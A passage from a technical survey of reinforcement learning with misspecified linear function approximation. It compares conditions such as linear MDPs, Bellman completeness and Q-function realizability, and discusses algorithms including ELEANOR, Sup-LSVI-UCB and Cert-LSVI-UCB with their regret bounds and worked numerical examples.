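The remaining factor $H$ is also necessary, up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose an episode is divided into blocks of $L$ steps, and a single sequence of actions in each block earns a reward of $\varepsilon$. One feature approximates the optimal Q-function to within $\varepsilon$ whichever sequences are rewarded, so it doesn't help find them. Du, Yang and Wang prove that a loss below $H\varepsilon/(2L)$ requires at least $0.1\,L\,2^L$ samples. For $H = 100$, a loss below $5\varepsilon$ requires at least about 1,000 samples, and a loss below $2.5\varepsilon$ at least 2.1 million. *Mitigating Covariate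 Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* also achieves a loss of order $H\varepsilon$, without sparsity but for coverable dynamics.

A different objective can also change how the loss depends on the error. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies a learner penalized for departing from a reference policy. The misspecification term in its regret bound is proportional to $\eta\zeta^2$ instead of $\zeta$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The paper leaves open whether a matching lower bound holds.

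The square appears because the best policy under the penalty is a smooth function of the estimated values. In a one-step problem, value estimates with an error of $\zeta$ lower the penalised objective by at most $\eta\zeta^2/2$. With $\eta = 10$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, this loss is at most 0.0005, whereas picking the action with the highest estimate can lose 0.02.

However, optimising the penalised objective can reduce the original reward by up to $(\log A)/\eta$, with $A$ actions and a uniform reference policy. Raising $\eta$ reduces this loss but increases $\eta\zeta^2/2$. The smallest possible sum of the two terms is $\zeta\sqrt{2\log A}$, which is again proportional to $\zeta$.

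## Can a condition weaker than linear dynamics be enough?

The floor in the previous section applies to processes whose transitions are within $\zeta$ of linear. Learning algorithms never use the transitions directly, only averages of value functions over the next state. Those averages can be exactly linear even when the transitions are as far from linear as possible. Several weaker conditions exploit this. Two of them still allow learning from a polynomial number of episodes, although fast algorithms are known only for special cases of each. The weakest condition does not allow learning from a polynomial number of episodes.

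### Four conditions in one small example

The conditions differ in which functions of the next state must have a linear average.

- In a linear MDP, the average of every function of the next state is linear in the current features.
- Under linear Bellman completeness, the optimal Bellman step turns every linear function into a linear function. This step takes a function $Q$ and returns the reward plus the average of $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.
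- Under linear $Q^\pi$ realizability, every policy's own Q-function is linear.
- Under linear $Q^*$ realizability, the optimal Q-function is linear.

A two-step process shows how these conditions differ. In the start state the learner chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, which give zero reward and lead deterministically to states $u$ and $v$ respectively. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have the same feature vector. A linear function must then give them the same value, so each condition requires something to be equal at $u$ and $v$. A linear MDP requires $u$ and $v$ to be the same state. Bellman completeness requires only that every linear function of the features has the same maximum over actions at both states. Linearity of $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ requires each policy to have the same expected return from $u$ as from $v$, and linearity of $Q^*$ requires this only of the optimal policy.

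| Second step | Linear MDP | Bellman complete | All $Q^\pi$ linear | $Q^*$ linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one action in each state, paying 0.5, with the same feature | no | yes | yes | yes |
| B: two actions in each state, paying 0.5 and 0, with the same two features in both states | no | yes | no | yes |
| C: one action in each state, paying 0.5, with different features | no | no | yes | yes |
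| D: two actions in each state, paying 0.5 and 0, with four different features | no | no | no | yes |

In B, a policy can take the good action at $u$ and the bad one at $v$, which makes $a$ worth 0.5 and $b$ worth 0 although they have the same features. In C, a linear function can assign 1 to $u$ and $-1$ to $v$, but no linear function at the first step can match both values. Process C is a version of an example in *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026).

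Zanette and colleagues proved in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* that neither Bellman completeness nor linear $Q^\pi$ implies the other. A linear MDP satisfies both, and either one makes $Q^*$ linear.

Processes A and C differ only in that C has an extra feature that distinguishes $u$ from $v$, and adding it breaks completeness. Ke and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback in practice, because a designer who is unsure about the features would normally add more of them. Adding features never breaks either of the two realizability conditions.

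An MDP that meets the weaker condition can still be very far from a linear MDP. Zanette and colleagues use a chain on which the learner starts in the middle and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The only rewards are at the two ends, and the learner has just enough steps to reach one of them. Two features are enough for the Bellman step to keep linear functions linear on all states the learner can reach, and for every policy's Q-function to be linear. The feature vector is $(1,0)$ for a move to the right after moving only right, $(0,1)$ for a move to the left after moving only left, and $(0,0)$ for everything else. With ten steps the learner can end up in 21 positions, so an exactly linear model of the transitions would need at least 21 features. Under the two given features $\zeta = 1$, because most feature vectors are zero, as in the hidden tree. The regret theorem for $\zeta$-approximate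 linear MDPs is therefore useless here, even though the value functions are exactly linear.

### Which functions the proof meets

Jin and colleagues made two observations about their own assumption. The LSVI-UCB proof applies the transitions only to the value estimates that the algorithm can produce, which have the form

$$V(s') = \min\Big\{\max_{a'}\ \langle\phi(s',a'),w\rangle + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s',a')^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s',a')},\ H\Big\}.$$

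The regret bound holds if the average of every such $V$ over next states is linear in the current features. These functions depend on the next state only through its feature vectors. In A and B, $u$ and $v$ have the same feature vectors, so LSVI-UCB keeps its guarantee there. It also keeps its guarantee on the chain.

Bellman completeness alone is not enough for LSVI-UCB, because the bonus is not linear. In the factory machine example with features $(1-x,\ x)$, suppose that two actions with the same features lead to different futures, one to a strain of 0.5 and the other to a coin flip between 0 and 1. If each future state has only one action, every linear function has the same average after both actions, but the bonus does not. If the data cover both feature directions equally, the bonus is proportional to 0.71 at strain 0.5 and to 1 at either extreme, so it is about 40 per cent larger after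 the coin flip. Regression at the earlier step cannot fit both values because the two actions have the same features, and such errors can grow from step to step.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* turns the same idea into an assumption. It requires the Bellman step to be within $\zeta$ of the function class at every state and action, but only for the value estimates that the algorithm computes in each episode. This is weaker than a condition on all value functions, though nobody can check it before running the algorithm.

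The other observation of Jin and colleagues limits how much the linearity condition can be weakened. An earlier section used two policies that differ in a single next state to prove that the transitions must be linear if every policy's Bellman step keeps every linear function linear. The same argument works when the steps are only approximately linear. If each step is within $\varepsilon$ of linear, and some linear $Q$ differs by $g$ between two actions at the state $x$, then subtracting the two policies' steps shows that the probability of reaching $x$ is within $2\varepsilon/g$ of linear. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $g = 1$, this bound is 0.02. It applies to each next state separately, so the total variation distance can still be large. It is also uninformative where $g$ is close to zero, which happens when the actions at $x$ have almost the same features.

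This result does not apply to either weaker condition, because each keeps only half of its premise. Completeness applies to every linear function but only with the action that maximises it, while linear $Q^\pi$ applies to every policy but only to that policy's true values.

### Inherent Bellman error

Completeness has a natural measure of failure. Write $\mathcal T_h$ for the optimal Bellman step at step $h$. The inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$ is the largest value over $h$ of

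$$\sup_{\theta'}\ \inf_{\theta}\ \sup_{s,a}\ \big|\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle - (\mathcal T_h Q_{\theta'})(s,a)\big|, \qquad Q_{\theta'}(s,a) = \langle\phi(s,a),\theta'\rangle,$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ range over weights that keep values within a fixed bound. In words, take the linear function that is worst for the features, apply one exact Bellman step, and measure how far the result is from the nearest linear function.

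Setting $\theta' = 0$ leaves only the reward in the Bellman backup, so $\mathcal I = 0$ forces the rewards to be linear. Completeness therefore implies the linear-cost assumption of the earlier section and adds a condition on the dynamics. Linear $Q^\pi$ does not imply linear rewards. If action $a$ gives reward 0.5 immediately and $b$ gives reward 0.5 one step later, the two can share a feature vector although their immediate rewards differ.

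In a $\zeta$-approximate linear MDP, $\mathcal I$ is at most of order $H\zeta$. A small $\mathcal I$ does not imply a small $\zeta$, since the chain has $\mathcal I = 0$ and $\zeta = 1$.

### How ELEANOR learns under low inherent Bellman error

A bonus at each state would make the value estimates nonlinear, so Zanette and colleagues put the optimism into the weights. Before each episode $k$, ELEANOR does the following.

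1. It fits weights backwards from the last step by least squares, as LSVI-UCB does, but adds no bonus.
2. It lets the weights at each step move away from the fit, inside an ellipsoid that is wide in directions with little data. With total reward scaled to at most 1, the ellipsoid's radius is of order $\sqrt d + \sqrt k\,\mathcal I$, which covers noise and misspecification.
3. It searches over the shifts at all $H$ steps together for the combination that gives the highest value at the start state, and plays the greedy policy for those weights.

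All value estimates remain linear, so each step adds at most $\mathcal I$ of new approximation error. The allowed set contains the best linear approximations to $Q^*$, so the value ELEANOR chooses at the start is at least the optimal value minus $H\mathcal I$. Its estimates may be pessimistic in later states, but the regret proof needs optimism only at the start.

As with LSVI-UCB, the growing factor $\sqrt k$ cancels against the shrinking uncertainty at visited pairs, which leaves an error of $\sqrt d\,\mathcal I$ per step. With rewards of up to 1 per step, and $\mathcal I$ measured on the same scale as the values,

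$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim dH^2\sqrt K + \sqrt d\,H\,\mathcal I\,K.$$

For $d = H = 10$ and $\mathcal I = 0.01$, the extra loss is about 0.3 per episode, with constants set to one. If $\mathcal I$ comes from an approximately linear MDP, substituting $H\zeta$ for it recovers the ELEANOR bound from the previous section, which matches the lower bound. Keeping the values linear also reduces the loss from noise by a factor of $\sqrt d$ compared with LSVI-UCB, because the proof no longer needs a covering argument for the bonus matrix.

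Zanette and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same two terms, so in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the factor of $\sqrt d$ on $\mathcal I$. Their proof uses a sequence of misspecified bandits like those in the previous section, so the same limit on the number of episodes should apply.

ELEANOR has to know $\mathcal I$ in advance, but step 3 is the bigger problem. A shift at one step changes the regression targets at all earlier steps through a maximum over actions, so the shifts have to be searched jointly, and nobody has found a fast way to do this. Qiao, Yin and Wang (2023), in *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs*, reduce how often the learner has to do the search, though each search is as hard as before. Their variant has the same regret bound and replans only when the determinant of the data matrix $\Lambda_h$ has doubled at some step.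 With $d = H = 10$, this happens at most about 1,700 times in a million episodes.

### Fast algorithms for Bellman-complete processes

Computationally efficient algorithms have been found for some special cases. One early algorithm is efficient if some policy can reach every feature direction. In 2024, Golowich and Moitra gave a method that is efficient when the number of actions is a small constant, but its running time is exponential in that number. It also assumes that the weights of all Q-functions are bounded, which completeness does not guarantee even when the reward weights are small.

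*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) removes both restrictions when only the start state and the rewards are random. Earlier work on that case needed a subroutine that could optimise over the features of all states and actions at once. The new algorithm only has to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by checking each action if there are finitely many.

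The algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues works with expected features, the average feature vectors used earlier for linear costs. If an agent follows any policy up to step $h$ and then a greedy policy for some linear function, completeness makes the resulting value linear in the first policy's expected features at step $h$. Data from a small set of policies therefore determine the values of all the others, provided that every policy's expected features are a linear combination, with bounded coefficients, of the expected features of policies in the set. The algorithm builds such a set one step at a time, then estimates the rewards and plans with these estimates, so it does not need to bound the weights of the Q-functions.

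The case with random transitions and many actions was still open in July 2026.

### Linear Q-functions for every policy

With a simulator, linear $Q^\pi$ is enough for efficient learning, as the previous section described. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) proved that it is also enough without a simulator, where a learner needs only a polynomial number of episodes.

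Their main finding is that these processes differ from linear MDPs only because of states where the choice of action hardly matters. The range of a state is the largest difference that the choice of action there can make to the Q-values of any policy. If every state has a range of at least $\alpha$, the process must be approximately linear, with an error proportional to the error $\eta$ in the Q-functions and with weights that grow as $\alpha$ shrinks. In process C, $u$ and $v$ have only one action each, so their range is zero. If the learner skips over them and adds their rewards to the first step, the problem has only one step, $a$ and $b$ both give a reward of 0.5, and the features fit this exactly.

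A learner that skips a state loses at most the state's range plus $2\eta$. With $H = 10$, a threshold of 0.01 and no error in the Q-functions, a learner that takes an arbitrary action in every low-range state loses at most 0.1 per episode. The learner doesn't know the ranges, so the SkippyEleanor algorithm estimates them from an ellipsoid that contains the weights of all policies' Q-functions. When the data contradict its predictions, the algorithm shrinks the ellipsoid and replans. The guarantee still holds if the errors in the Q-functions are polynomially small. SkippyEleanor includes a version of ELEANOR's search, so it isn't computationally efficient.

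Ke and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm without a simulator, again for deterministic transitions with random rewards and start states. The difficulty is that a learner can measure a policy's Q-function only by running that policy, and each improvement to the policy makes the earlier measurements obsolete.

1. If past data already cover every action in a state well, the learner takes the action with the highest estimate. From then on it freezes that choice.
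2. If some action is not well covered, the learner tries it.
3. After the episode, it finds the last step at which the action was not well covered and stores the total reward from that step onwards. It discards the rest.

After that last step, the episode passed only through pairs that were already well covered and whose actions will not change. Because the transitions are deterministic, any later episode that reaches the same pair would follow the same path from there, so the stored total stays valid. With random transitions, a later episode could instead reach a state where the policy is still changing.

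The regret is of order $dH^3\sqrt K$. With $d = H = 10$ and constants and logarithms set to one, this bound falls below the maximum possible loss after a million episodes, ten times as many as LSVI-UCB needs on a linear MDP. The restriction to deterministic transitions is less severe than it sounds, because in standard benchmarks such as CartPole and the MuJoCo robots most of the randomness is in the starting position.

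This result relies on linearity for all policies. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) shows that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard if the Q-functions are linear only for a subclass of policies.

### A linear optimal Q-function alone

The haystack examples of the previous section needed a small error in the Q-function. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that learning can be exponentially hard with no error at all, when only $Q^*$ is linear. Even with a simulator, a learner may need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of $d$ and $H$ just to choose a good action in a single state.

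In their construction, each state has a very large number of actions with nearly perpendicular features, and the weights of $Q^*$ equal the features of one of them. That action has a clear advantage at the start, but the advantage shrinks by a constant factor at each later step. Rewards are random and come only at the end, so the learner has to detect an exponentially small difference in expected reward from noisy samples. This noise is essential, because in a fully deterministic process a known algorithm takes a suboptimal action in at most $d$ episodes.

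The same paper also shows that least-squares value iteration succeeds with about $H^5d^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries for a loss of $\delta$. With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 1$, that is 2.4 million queries for three steps and $10^{16}$ for ten, so the condition is somewhat useful when episodes are very short.

Linear dynamics are not always necessary, because linear optimal value functions can be enough. According to *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022), if either $Q^*$ or the optimal value function $V^*$ is linear, a polynomial number of samples is enough for a constant number of actions, but exponential lower bounds apply once there are more actions than features. If both functions are linear, a polynomial number is enough however many actions there are.

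Finding a good policy can still be computationally infeasible. Kane and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it when $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are both linear, even with two actions and deterministic transitions. Few researchers believe that NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

They hide a logic puzzle in the process. A state is an assignment of true or false to the puzzle's variables. The learner sees a clause that the assignment violates and picks one of its three variables to flip. At least one of the three flips brings the assignment closer to the solution, so a path always exists, and the large reward is at the solution. A fast learner would therefore be a fast solver for the puzzle. (The version with two actions splits each three-way choice into two.)

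The table collects the results for exact versions of the conditions. "Polynomial" refers to $d$, $H$ and the inverse of the accuracy.

| Condition | Episodes needed without a simulator | Fast algorithm without a simulator | Samples needed with a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | polynomial | yes | polynomial |
| Bellman completeness | polynomial | for few actions or deterministic transitions | polynomial |
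| All $Q^\pi$ linear | polynomial | for deterministic transitions | polynomial |
| $Q^*$ and $V^*$ linear | polynomial | none, unless NP = RP | polynomial |
| Only $Q^*$ linear | exponential with many actions | none with many actions | exponential with many actions |

### Learning from fixed data

A learner limited to a fixed data set depends much more on completeness than one that can collect its own data. Weisz and colleagues describe a concurrent result showing that learning from a fixed data set remains exponentially hard with linear Q-functions, even under an assumption about how the data were collected.

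This can happen in a process with one feature. Each step has a "full" state with feature 1 and a "half" state with feature 0.5, each with a single action. The half state gives no reward and leads to the full state at the next step. Before the last step, the data contain only half states. At the last step, they contain the full state, where the reward is 1 with a tiny probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

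Suppose the learner knows that the Q-function is linear at every step. The full state then has twice the value of the half state, which has the same value as the next full state. The full state's value therefore doubles with each step back, from $p$ at the end to $2^{H-1}p$ at the start. With 20 steps, the first full state has value 1 if $p = 2^{-19}$ and value 0 if $p = 0$. The learner needs about half a million samples of the last reward to tell these two cases apart, even though the data cover the only feature direction at every step and the Q-functions are exactly linear in both cases. A learner that could collect its own data would only need to visit the first full state once.

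Completeness fails in this process because the full states before the last step give their whole value as immediate reward and end the episode. The Bellman step from a half state therefore depends on the weight at the next step, while the one from a full state does not.

With low inherent Bellman error and good data, errors add over the steps instead of multiplying. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data at each step. As long as the value estimates stay linear and bounded, the inequality behind ELEANOR's bound limits the misspecification error of a fitted value to $(1+1/\sqrt\kappa)\,\mathcal I$ at each step. The greedy policy therefore loses at most $2H(1+1/\sqrt\kappa)\,\mathcal I$, plus noise. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, $\kappa$ is at most $1/d$, so $1/\sqrt\kappa$ is at least $\sqrt d$ even for ideal data. For poor data,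 it can be far larger.

Some methods for evaluating a given policy can tolerate a failure of completeness. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights the data to match the states that the policy visits, and measures the inherent Bellman error on average over those states. In one case it analyzes with linear features, the bound includes the product of the weight error and the Bellman error. If both errors are 0.1, the product is 0.01, and if either is zero, the term disappears.

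### When the randomness comes from outside

A learner doesn't need to explore if it knows how its actions affect the process and only an outside influence is unknown. A battery operator, for example, knows how charging changes the stored energy but not how the price will move. The price doesn't depend on what the operator does, so the operator can use each day's prices to calculate what any other policy would have earned.

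*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* proves regret bounds for this setting. Its algorithm estimates the price process from past data and computes Bellman updates at $N$ chosen "anchor" states. It fits a linear function to them and acts greedily, without a bonus. With $|\Xi|$ possible values of the outside influence and $\lambda_0$ the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the anchors,

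$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim \Big(H+\sqrt{N/\lambda_0}\Big)|\Xi|H\sqrt K + \frac{H}{\sqrt{\lambda_0}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}\,K,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}$ is an inherent Bellman error for this setting.

The factor that multiplies the approximation error depends on anchors that the designer chooses, so the designer can calculate it in advance. In the paper's storage problem, the features interpolate between neighbouring anchors, which gives $\lambda_0 = 1$ and an extra loss of $H\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}$ per episode. For $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{BE}} = 0.01$, the extra loss is 0.1, whatever the number of features.

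The guarantee requires the learner to know everything except the outside influence. If the learner does not know the rewards, or does not know how its actions change the state, every exploitation-only algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to $K$ on some process, which can be small and tabular.

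## Can better algorithms reduce the loss, or do without knowing the size of the error?

LSVI-UCB has two weaknesses when the process is only approximately linear. Its bonus requires $\zeta$ as an input, which is unknown in practice, and its extra loss of $\zeta dH^2$ per episode is $\sqrt d$ times the lower bound that Hu and colleagues proved. An algorithm given $\zeta$ could remove the factor $\sqrt d$ with a sharper inequality. Vial and colleagues removed both weaknesses in 2021 by changing which data go into each regression.

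### Sorting the data by uncertainty

At each step of the episode, LSVI-UCB runs a single regression on all $k$ past episodes. For a state-action pair with uncertainty $u$, the model's error can shift the estimate by up to $2H\zeta\sqrt k\,u$, so the bonus has to grow with $k$.

Sup-LSVI-UCB, the algorithm of Vial and colleagues, splits the data for each step into $L$ separate sets, or levels. Each level has its own matrix $\Lambda_l$ and weights, computed only from its own data. To choose an action in a state, the learner starts at level 1 with all actions and does the following at each level $l$.

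1. It computes the uncertainty of every remaining action from the data in level $l$.
2. If some action's uncertainty is above $2^{-l}$, it takes the most uncertain action, stores the result in level $l$ and stops.
3. Otherwise, noise can move each estimate by at most about $\alpha 2^{-l}$, where $\alpha$ is of order $dH$. The learner drops every action whose estimate is more than $2\alpha 2^{-l}$ below the best one and goes on to level $l+1$.
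4. If it gets through all $L$ levels, it takes the action with the highest estimate and stores nothing.

The rule in step 2 limits the size of each level. Every stored data point had a squared uncertainty above $4^{-l}$, and these squares add up to about $d$, so level $l$ never holds more than about $d\,4^l$ points. When the learner relies on the level's estimates in step 3, the uncertainty is at most $2^{-l}$. The model's error can then shift an estimate by at most

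$$2H\zeta\cdot\sqrt{d\,4^l}\cdot 2^{-l} = 2H\zeta\sqrt d,$$

up to logarithms. This limit is the same at every level and does not grow with the number of episodes. The bonus doesn't need to cover it, so the algorithm never uses $\zeta$.

This much exploration does not add too much regret because the learner explores longest when the remaining actions are nearly optimal. It can explore at level $l$ in $d\,4^l$ episodes, but by then only actions within about $\alpha 2^{-l}$ of the best remain (ignoring the model's error), so the total regret from that level is about $d\alpha 2^l$ per step. If the deepest level has $2^L = \sqrt{K/d}$, the regret over all $H$ steps is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, the same as that of LSVI-UCB on an exactly linear process.

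The method works on the example where LinUCB fails. In the first half of the example, the features have length 0.1 and the rewards give the regression weights the wrong signs. An uncertainty of 0.1 is below the thresholds of levels 1 to 3 (0.5, 0.25 and 0.125), so these data go into level 4 and deeper. When the good action with features $(2,1)$ appears, levels 1 to 3 are still empty and its uncertainty there is 2.2. The learner tries it 4 times at level 1, 16 times at level 2 and 64 times at level 3, and gets a reward of $\tfrac12$ each time. At level 4, another 256 tries outweigh the misleading data. The learner never picks the worthless action, whereas LinUCB ends up picking it in every round.

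Sup-LSVI-UCB makes two additions to handle episodes with many steps. First, when the learner explores, it may take an action with a low estimated value, which would steer earlier steps away from a state it should visit. The algorithm therefore values such a state at the best estimate from the previous level plus $2\alpha 2^{-l}$. Second, dropping actions makes the value estimates jump when the weights change slightly, which breaks the covering argument in the proof for LSVI-UCB. The algorithm therefore rounds its weights and inverse matrices to a fine grid, so that it can produce only finitely many value functions.

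### The price of not knowing the error

The user of Sup-LSVI-UCB chooses a tolerance $\tau$, which sets the deepest threshold at $2^{-L} = \tau/\sqrt d$. At that level, the remaining noise is about as large as the bias from a model error of $\tau$. With high probability, and up to logarithms,

$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim \sqrt{d^3H^4\min\{K,\,d^2/\tau^2\}} + \sqrt{H^3K} + \sqrt d\,H^2K\max\{\zeta,\tau\}.$$

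If $\tau$ does not depend on $K$, the levels eventually fill up, and memory and running time per episode stop growing. With $d = 10$ and $\tau = 0.001$, this takes about $d^2/\tau^2 = 10^8$ stored episodes. Setting $\tau = d/\sqrt K$ makes the tolerance shrink with the length of the run, but memory then grows as it does for LSVI-UCB.

The table compares the bounds for rewards of up to 1 per step. Randomised LSVI adds random noise to its estimates instead of a bonus. The last column assumes $d = 100$, $H = 10$ and $\zeta = 0.001$, with constants and logarithms set to one.

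| Algorithm | Needs $\zeta$ | Regret on an exactly linear process | Extra loss per episode | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | yes | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | $\zeta dH^2$ | 10 |
| Randomised LSVI | yes | $\sqrt{d^4H^5K}$ | $\zeta dH^2$ | 10 |
| ELEANOR (no efficient implementation) | yes | $dH^2\sqrt K$ | $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ | 1 |
| Sup-LSVI-UCB, $\tau = d/\sqrt K$ | no | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ | 1 |
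| Lower bound for any algorithm | – | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ | $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ | 1 |

Up to logarithmic factors, the extra loss of Sup-LSVI-UCB matches the lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. At each level, however, the model's error may cause the learner to drop an action that is better than the remaining ones by order $H\zeta\sqrt d$, and these mistakes add up over the levels. The extra loss therefore contains a factor of $(\log K)^{3/2}$, where LSVI-UCB has only the square root of a logarithm. With ten million episodes of ten steps, a failure probability of 1 per cent and hidden constants set to one, Sup-LSVI-UCB has the smaller bound on the extra loss only above about 2,000 features. For small $d$, its advantage is that it does not need to know $\zeta$.

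Another way to handle an unknown $\zeta$ is to run several copies of an algorithm, each with a different guess of its value, and let a master algorithm choose among them. Vial and colleagues point out that this approach requires a regret bound for every copy, and that the explicit results for approximately linear MDPs use ELEANOR, which is computationally inefficient.

In one-step problems, not knowing the size of the error increases the loss by only the single logarithmic factor that Lattimore and colleagues found for a fixed set of actions. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves the same result when the available actions follow a Markov chain.

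Not knowing the size of the error hurts much more when the learner has to certify its answer. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies a learner that must name every action within a given distance of the best and then stop. Without an upper bound on the model's error, the linear model can't speed up this task, because any set of rewards is consistent with a linear model plus a large enough error. According to the paper's analysis, a modified algorithm that knows such a bound needs as many rounds as it would if the model were perfectly linear.

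The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. Sup-LSVI-UCB guarantees a loss of order $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ per episode, but a learner that doesn't know $\zeta$ can't work out how large this is, so it may be doing well without being able to prove it.

### Nonlinear function classes

The analysis for uniform errors also applies to nonlinear functions. Suppose the learner fits its estimates with a class of $N$ functions, and the best function in the class is within $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. Over $K$ rounds of a one-step problem, that function's total squared error can be up to $K\zeta^2$, even without noise. The learner must therefore keep every function whose total squared distance from the learner's best fit is below about $\log N + K\zeta^2$, instead of $\log N$.

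The eluder dimension $D$, which measures how often new actions can surprise the learner, takes the place of $d$. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for the sum of the bonuses then gives

$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim \sqrt{K\cdot D\,(\log N + K\zeta^2)} \le \sqrt{DK\log N} + \zeta K\sqrt D,$$

which has the same form as the linear bound.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* uses this approach for a learner that is penalized for leaving a reference policy. It adds $\zeta$ to the bonus and a term of order $K\zeta^2$ to the regression's uncertainty measure. The extra loss per $H$-step episode is of order $\eta H^3\zeta^2$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. With $H = 10$, $\eta = 10$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, this is 1 out of a possible 10.

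The method requires the value of $\zeta$. For cases where $\zeta$ is unknown, the paper proposes a master algorithm over a grid of guesses, each half the one before. For a million episodes, eleven guesses from 1 down to about 0.001 are enough. One of them is between $\zeta$ and $2\zeta$ unless $\zeta$ is smaller than the last guess.

### Constant regret when the best action is clearly better

The constant-regret result mentioned earlier, for processes in which the best action is clearly better than the others, builds on the same levels. Zhang and colleagues call their algorithm Cert-LSVI-UCB. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest nonzero difference, over all states and steps, between the value of the best action and that of another action. The regret bound of order $d^3H^5/\Delta$ holds with high probability, provided that

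$$\zeta < \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt d\,H^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. At this threshold, the general extra loss of $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ per episode equals the gap. The algorithm needs neither $\zeta$ nor $\Delta$ as an input.

Cert-LSVI-UCB adds a consistency check to Sup-LSVI-UCB. At each level $l$, the learner estimates the value of the current state and forms an interval of plus or minus $3\cdot 2^{-l}$ around the estimate, with values rescaled so that the noise is of order $2^{-l}$. This interval should overlap those from earlier levels. If it does not, either the model's error or bad luck has made the estimate inaccurate, so the learner goes back to the action that looked best at the previous level and stores no data. With high probability, the check never fails in an exactly linear process, and otherwise fails only at levels so deep that $2^{-l}$ is about as small as the bias from the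 model's error.

The check also makes the bound independent of $K$. The number of levels grows with $\log K$, and in earlier proofs the number of value functions the regression had to allow for grew with it. With the check, all levels beyond $l$ together can change a value estimate by at most $6\cdot 2^{-l}$, so the proof can ignore the deep levels.

The gap makes the total loss finite in three steps.

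1. For any $\varepsilon$ above about $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$, Zhang and colleagues prove that, at each step, the learner's remaining loss is $\varepsilon$ or more in at most about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, even if it runs forever.
2. Every wrong action costs at least $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is above the threshold, setting $\varepsilon = \Delta$ shows that the learner takes a wrong action at a given step in at most about $d^3H^4/\Delta^2$ episodes.
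3. Mistakes of size $\varepsilon$ cost about $\varepsilon\cdot d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2 = d^3H^4/\varepsilon$ in total. The smallest mistakes cost the most, so each step contributes about $d^3H^4/\Delta$, and $H$ steps give $d^3H^5/\Delta$.

In problems with several steps, unlike those with one, a policy may be wrong only in a state that it reaches one time in a million. Its expected loss is then far below $\Delta$ although it is not optimal, so counting the episodes with an expected loss above $\Delta$ would miss it. Zhang and colleagues instead count the mistakes that the learner makes along its path, and show that the total expected loss is at most a constant times that count, plus a term of order $H^2$.

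Suppose $d = H = 10$, an episode can earn up to 10, and the best action is always better than the others by at least $\Delta = 0.1$. The threshold formula then gives $\zeta < 0.0003$, so the linear model must predict the probability of every event to within 0.03 percentage points. The proof, however, requires $\zeta \le 3\times10^{-9}$, which is about 100,000 times stricter. It uses levels as fine as $2^{-L}\le 0.01\Delta/H$, which here means $L = 14$, and at that level it requires $2^{-14} \ge 12\sqrt d\,H\cdot 14^{1.5}\,\zeta$.

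The regret bound is also large, at $10^9$ for these numbers with constants and logarithms set to one. It falls below the maximum possible loss after 100 million episodes. At $\zeta = 0.0003$, it becomes smaller than the general bound for Sup-LSVI-UCB only after about seven billion.

The bound holds with high probability, but it has a small chance $\delta$ of failing, and the loss may then grow with every episode. The expected regret therefore contains a term proportional to $\delta K$. Choosing $\delta = 1/K$ removes that term but multiplies the main one by $\log K$. This factor agrees with the $\log K$ in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 lower bound on expected regret.

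A limit on the error similar to the threshold seems to be necessary. In one-step problems, positive and negative results together place the boundary for efficient learning at an error of about $\Delta/\sqrt d$. For longer episodes, the hard examples of Du and colleagues need an error of about $\Delta\sqrt{H/d}$, which is $H^{2.5}$ times the threshold, or about 300 times for ten steps. These examples also use the weaker entrywise measure of error, so they don't settle how large the total variation error can be while still allowing efficient learning.

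The condition also limits the error at very bad actions, even though a learner could rule them out despite a large error. The gap-adjusted condition for bandits avoids this restriction, and *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* notes that a concurrent 2024 paper extends it to reinforcement learning.

### Simulations with a controlled error

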